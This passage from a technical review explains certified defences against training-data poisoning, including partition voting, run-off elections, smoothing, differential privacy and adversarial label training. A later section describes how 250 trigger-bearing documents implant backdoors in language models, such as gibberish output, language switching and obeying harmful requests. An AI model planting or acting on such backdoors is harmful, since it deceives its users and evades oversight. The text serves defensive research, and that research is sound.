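*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that voting may be close to the best possible defence. The conjecture is that if even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N, up to a constant factor. Voting with about N/n partitions comes within a constant factor of this limit if the networks are as data-efficient as possible. If the conjecture is true, large improvements will have to come from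 learners that need less data rather than from better voting schemes.

### Counting the votes more carefully

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) gets some further improvement from the same data by using each example to train several networks. The method splits the data into kd small pieces and gives each piece to d of kd networks, so each network still trains on 1/k of the data and each example still reaches 1/k of the networks. The defender knows which group of networks each piece can affect, and the attacker gains nothing by changing a network that already votes for the runner-up.

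With d = 5, the earlier vote becomes 160 to 90 among 250 networks, a lead of 70. If one example could flip five of the winner's votes, it would cut the lead by 10, and seven examples would produce a tie as before. But if every group of five contains at least one network that already votes for the runner-up, each example cuts the lead by at most 8, so the prediction survives eight examples. In practice the gains were modest. With k = 50 and d = 32, this way of counting enlarged the certificate for 38% of CIFAR-10 test images, by 1.2 changes on average.

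*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) instead uses two rounds of voting. The first round picks the two classes with the most votes. In the second round, every network votes for whichever of those two it scores higher, so networks that first voted for another class still affect the result.

Suppose 50 networks give 25 votes to cat, 15 to dog and 10 to fox, with ties going to cat. In a simple vote, cat is safe against five changes. If eight of the ten fox networks prefer cat to dog, cat wins a run-off between the top two by 33 to 17, and that lead is safe against eight changes. The attacker could instead lift both dog and fox above cat in the first round, but that would take nine changes. Getting fox into the run-off in place of dog takes only about three, but if 12 of the 15 dog networks prefer cat to fox, fox needs 13 changes to beat cat. The run-off result is therefore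 certified against eight changes.

The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each method classified correctly and certified, with k = 50. In the last two rows, each of the 50 voters averages several networks trained on the same partition with different random seeds.

| Method | Networks trained | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple vote | 50 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
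| Finite aggregation | 1,600 | 61.3% | 50.3% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| Finite aggregation with run-off | 1,600 | 62.6% | 52.6% | 38.8% | 22.0% |
| Averaged voters with run-off | 800 | 61.9% | 52.7% | 41.5% | 27.5% |
| Averaged voters with run-off | 1,600 | 66.0% | 61.5% | 56.1% | 47.6% |

The last row is surprising because doubling the number of networks per voter from 16 to 32 raised the result at 20 changes from 27.5% to 47.6%, but made almost no difference in the paper's other tests. Something else about the training may have changed as well.

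Adding a run-off to the simple vote needs no extra training but slightly lowers accuracy on clean data. Finite aggregation needs much more training. With k = 250 on one graphics processor, training took about three hours for the simple vote, with or without a run-off, and about 47 hours for finite aggregation with d = 16.

### When the attacker can change only labels

If the images are trustworthy, all the networks can learn features from the whole dataset without its labels. Each partition then needs only a few labels to train a simple classifier on those features. Levine and Feizi found that this recovered most of the accuracy lost to partitioning. With 1,000 partitions of 50 labels each, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 89.0%, and the median certificate covered 392 flipped labels.

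An experiment on handwritten 1s and 7s took partitioning to the extreme, with a single label in each of 13,007 partitions. A clustering algorithm first sorts the images into two groups without using labels, and each label then votes on which group is which digit. The accuracy was 95.5%, and every correct prediction was safe against flips of 5,952 labels (46%). This works because the two digits form clearly separate groups.

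The guarantee from a simple vote rests on the assumption that one flipped label is enough to control a network. Mohgaonkar and colleagues replace this assumption with a certificate for each network, and compute the fewest flips that could change enough votes. For example, suppose ten networks vote 9 to 1 with ties going to the winner, and changing any one network's vote takes 40 flips. The attacker has to change five votes, which takes 200 flips, so the prediction is safe against up to 199, compared with four under the simple count.

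On CIFAR-10, using infinitely wide networks trained on squared error, this method certified a median of 219 flips with ten partitions and 173 with 1,000. In several tests, a single network trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than the vote. The researchers conclude that heavy partitioning may waste the robustness of a good model. That conclusion probably depends on the model, since Levine and Feizi's 1,000 classifiers reached 392, and it also requires a tight certificate for each network. For networks of finite width, they used the looser parameter bounds of Abstract Gradient Training.

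### Randomised smoothing

Voting limits how many networks a training example can affect. Smoothing adds enough random noise to the training data to make a few deliberate changes hard to distinguish from the noise. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues applied smoothing to labels in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020). The smoothed prediction is the one most classifiers would make if many were trained, each on a copy of the data in which each label was flipped independently with probability q.

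Suppose there are two classes, the noise reverses each label with probability q = 0.4, and 90% of the noisy classifiers agree. If the attacker flips one label, the reversed label appears in 60% of the noisy training sets instead of 40%, which makes those sets 1.5 times as common. In the worst case, all the disagreement came from those sets, so it grows by the same factor, from 10% to 15%. Extending this calculation to more flips with binomial probabilities gives at most 48.4% disagreement after ten flips and 53.4% after eleven. The prediction is therefore certified against ten flips, the largest number for which the bound stays below 50%.

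For a neural network, estimating the 90% would mean training a large number of networks on noisy data, and the certificate would hold only with high probability. Linear least squares avoids both problems because its prediction for a test input is Σᵢ cᵢyᵢ, where the coefficients cᵢ depend on the features but not on the labels. Under random flips, this is a weighted sum of independent random signs whose average is 1 − 2q times the original prediction. The defender can calculate or bound the probability that the sum changes sign, without training any noisy classifiers, so the certificate is deterministic. In an SVM or a network, the coefficients depend on the labels, so every noisy set of labels needs its own training run.

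Levine and Feizi report that the method certified a median of 175 flips on CIFAR-10, using features from a deep network trained without labels. On MNIST with all ten digits, its accuracy was below 60%. Least squares now also has a more direct certificate. Mohgaonkar and colleagues can certify kernel regression without noise, in the same way as their heavily regularised SVM, because the coefficients are fixed.

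Smoothing has given much weaker guarantees against changed features. Levine and Feizi describe a method that adds noise to the training images. For the 13,007 images of 1s and 7s, its largest reported certificate covered a total change of only two pixels across the whole training set.

Training each network on a random subset of the data is more similar to voting. On CIFAR-10, this method certified under 40% of images against 10 added points and under 25% against 20, with a 0.1% chance of error. Wang and colleagues report that fixed partitions certified 46% and 34% against the same numbers of added points, with no chance of error.

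### What differential privacy gives

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of a randomised calculation. In the definition that Sosnin and colleagues use, a training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one example and any set S of possible results,

probability of S on one dataset ≤ e^ε × probability of S on the other + δ.

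Training usually achieves this by limiting each example's gradient and adding noise. The definition applies to poisoning if S is the set of all models that an attacker would like to produce. With δ = 0, applying the inequality r times shows that r poisoned examples can multiply the probability of S by at most e^(rε).

This guarantee is useful only for very small attacks. With ε = 1, ten poisoned examples could raise a one-in-a-million chance of failure to about 2.2%. With 14, the bound exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. To keep 250 poisoned examples from raising the chance of failure 100-fold, ε would have to be at most 0.018, while values of 1 or more are common in practice. The guarantee also concerns the probability of harm over random training runs, so it can't certify the model from a single run.

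### Training against flipped labels

In adversarial training, the learner practises against an attacker during training. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, apply this to labels with a method called FLORAL. It trains a kernel SVM by repeating four steps:

1. Rank the training points by their multipliers in the current SVM, and select the top B.
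2. Flip the labels of k of these points, chosen at random.
3. Take one gradient step on the SVM's dual problem, using the flipped labels.
4. Move the multipliers back to the nearest values that the dual problem allows.

Points with large multipliers have the most influence on the boundary. An attacker that maximised the hinge loss instead would target points far from the boundary, which are easy to recognise as outliers. In Bal and colleagues' experiments, B was twice k, so each selected point had a one-in-two chance of being flipped in any round.

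The training algorithm provably converges to an equilibrium between learner and attacker if it starts close enough to one and takes small enough steps. This result concerns the algorithm's stability and does not bound the harm that poisoned labels can do.

FLORAL reached a final accuracy of 86.5% on Moon, a synthetic dataset of 2,000 points, when 20% of the labels were flipped. An ordinary SVM with the same settings reached 77.1%, and a neural network trained against altered features reached 85.3%.

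FLORAL can be used with a neural network by taking the output of the network's last hidden layer as features and replacing the final classifier with FLORAL's SVM. Bal and colleagues did this with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on film reviews from IMDB. The table gives the accuracy at the end of training.

| Labels flipped | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Ordinary SVM on RoBERTa features | FLORAL on RoBERTa features |
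|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| 25% | 86.1% | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| 40% | 77.2% | 85.8% | 86.4% |

Nearly all the improvement over RoBERTa comes from using an SVM on its features. The adversarial training adds at most about half a percentage point.

The attack on IMDB flipped the labels of points that were influential for a RoBERTa model trained on clean data, so it was not designed to defeat FLORAL. FLORAL also did well against three label attacks from earlier research, but Bal and colleagues warn that it may do less well against others, as with any defence without a certificate.

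### How few documents can poison a language model

Large language models learn from text that almost anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models get larger. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

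They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (words or word fragments). A successful backdoor makes the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears and behave normally otherwise.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents.

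Smaller experiments gave similar results for a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in experiments that fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests containing a trigger.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and 13 billion parameters is small for a current model, so the number of poisoned documents needed could be different for other attacks or much larger models. The failure with 100 documents doesn't show that 100 are harmless either, since the researchers did not optimise their text.

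### What a voting certificate would require

Each of 250 added documents could land in a different partition and change one vote. The defender can certify a prediction against all of them only if the winning label leads by at least 500 votes, or 501 if it would lose a tie. The defender therefore has to train at least 500 models, and with exactly 500 they must all agree.

If the defender split the 260 billion training tokens of the largest model in the study among 500 models, each would get 520 million. At the study's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth of the original size. Models that small would be far less capable and would probably disagree too often to give a useful certificate. The defender could instead train 500 full-sized models on the same shares, but they would still lack data, and every answer would require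 running all 500.

The guarantee from a simple vote is also very pessimistic here, because it assumes that one poisoned document can take over a whole model. In the experiments, 100 were too few to take over any of the models. If a defender could prove that each of ten models withstands 100 poisoned documents, changing a unanimous vote would take at least 505, because the attacker would need 101 in the training data of each of five models. Mohgaonkar and colleagues take this approach, but their certificates cover only flipped labels. Nobody knows how to prove that a language model withstands a given number of poisoned documents.

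### Certificates for fine-tuned language models

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, used voting only for the fine-tuning stage, which let them train 500 voters. Each voter was a copy of the same pretrained model with a billion parameters, fine-tuned on 100 examples of choosing the right software tool for a request. They trained only a small set of additional weights for each copy.

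The median certificate covered about 249 changes to the 50,000 examples, almost the maximum for 500 voters. The vote chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker don't compare this with one model fine-tuned on all the examples, so it is unclear how much accuracy voting loses. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds, although running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay. Training only the last three layers made the vote about six times faster, but reduced the accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 changes.

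Longer texts are harder to certify because the models vote on one token at a time and every later token depends on the earlier ones. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish a guarantee of stability, which means that no token changes, from a guarantee of validity, which means that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful text, even if other changes are possible.

Suppose 20 models give three words 10, 6 and 4 votes. An attacker can make the second word win by changing three votes. For a word with no votes to win, the attacker must change six, because both leading words must also fall below the new word's total. For example, moving five votes from the first word and one from the second gives the new word 6 votes and leaves the others with 5, 5 and 4.

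They tested this on preference data, which teach a model which answers people like, with 20 voters and three small language models. Against nine changes, a simple vote guaranteed that the first token would stay the same for 10% to 46% of prompts, and a run-off election raised this to between 42% and 62%. The guaranteed text averaged only about six tokens with the simple vote and eight with the run-off, even against a single change.

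Validity lasted longer, and an attacker making nine changes could not force the first eight or nine tokens, on average, of a chosen harmful answer. Ghitu and Wicker report much better results when the attacker has to succeed on many prompts at once, but their printed program for this case has two conditions the wrong way round. As the program is written, the attacker can never change a model that isn't already voting for the harmful text. If their code has the same error, the certificates for this case are too strong.

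Voting also worked well in tests against actual attacks, which poisoned 10% of the preference data to make the models insert particular names or topics, such as Tesla, into their answers. For one model, the attacks succeeded up to 49% of the time without voting and less than 6% of the time with it. The certificates cover far less poison than this, so they do not guarantee the low success rate.

These certificates, like those computed on frozen features, assume clean pretraining. If the pretraining text contained 250 poisoned documents, all 500 copies could inherit the same backdoor and vote for the attacker's chosen output. No one seems to have published a certificate that covers the pretraining data of a large language model. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a survey of web security, calls preventing poisoning at this scale an open challenge. It recommends checking where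 training data come from, removing anomalous examples and training with differential privacy.
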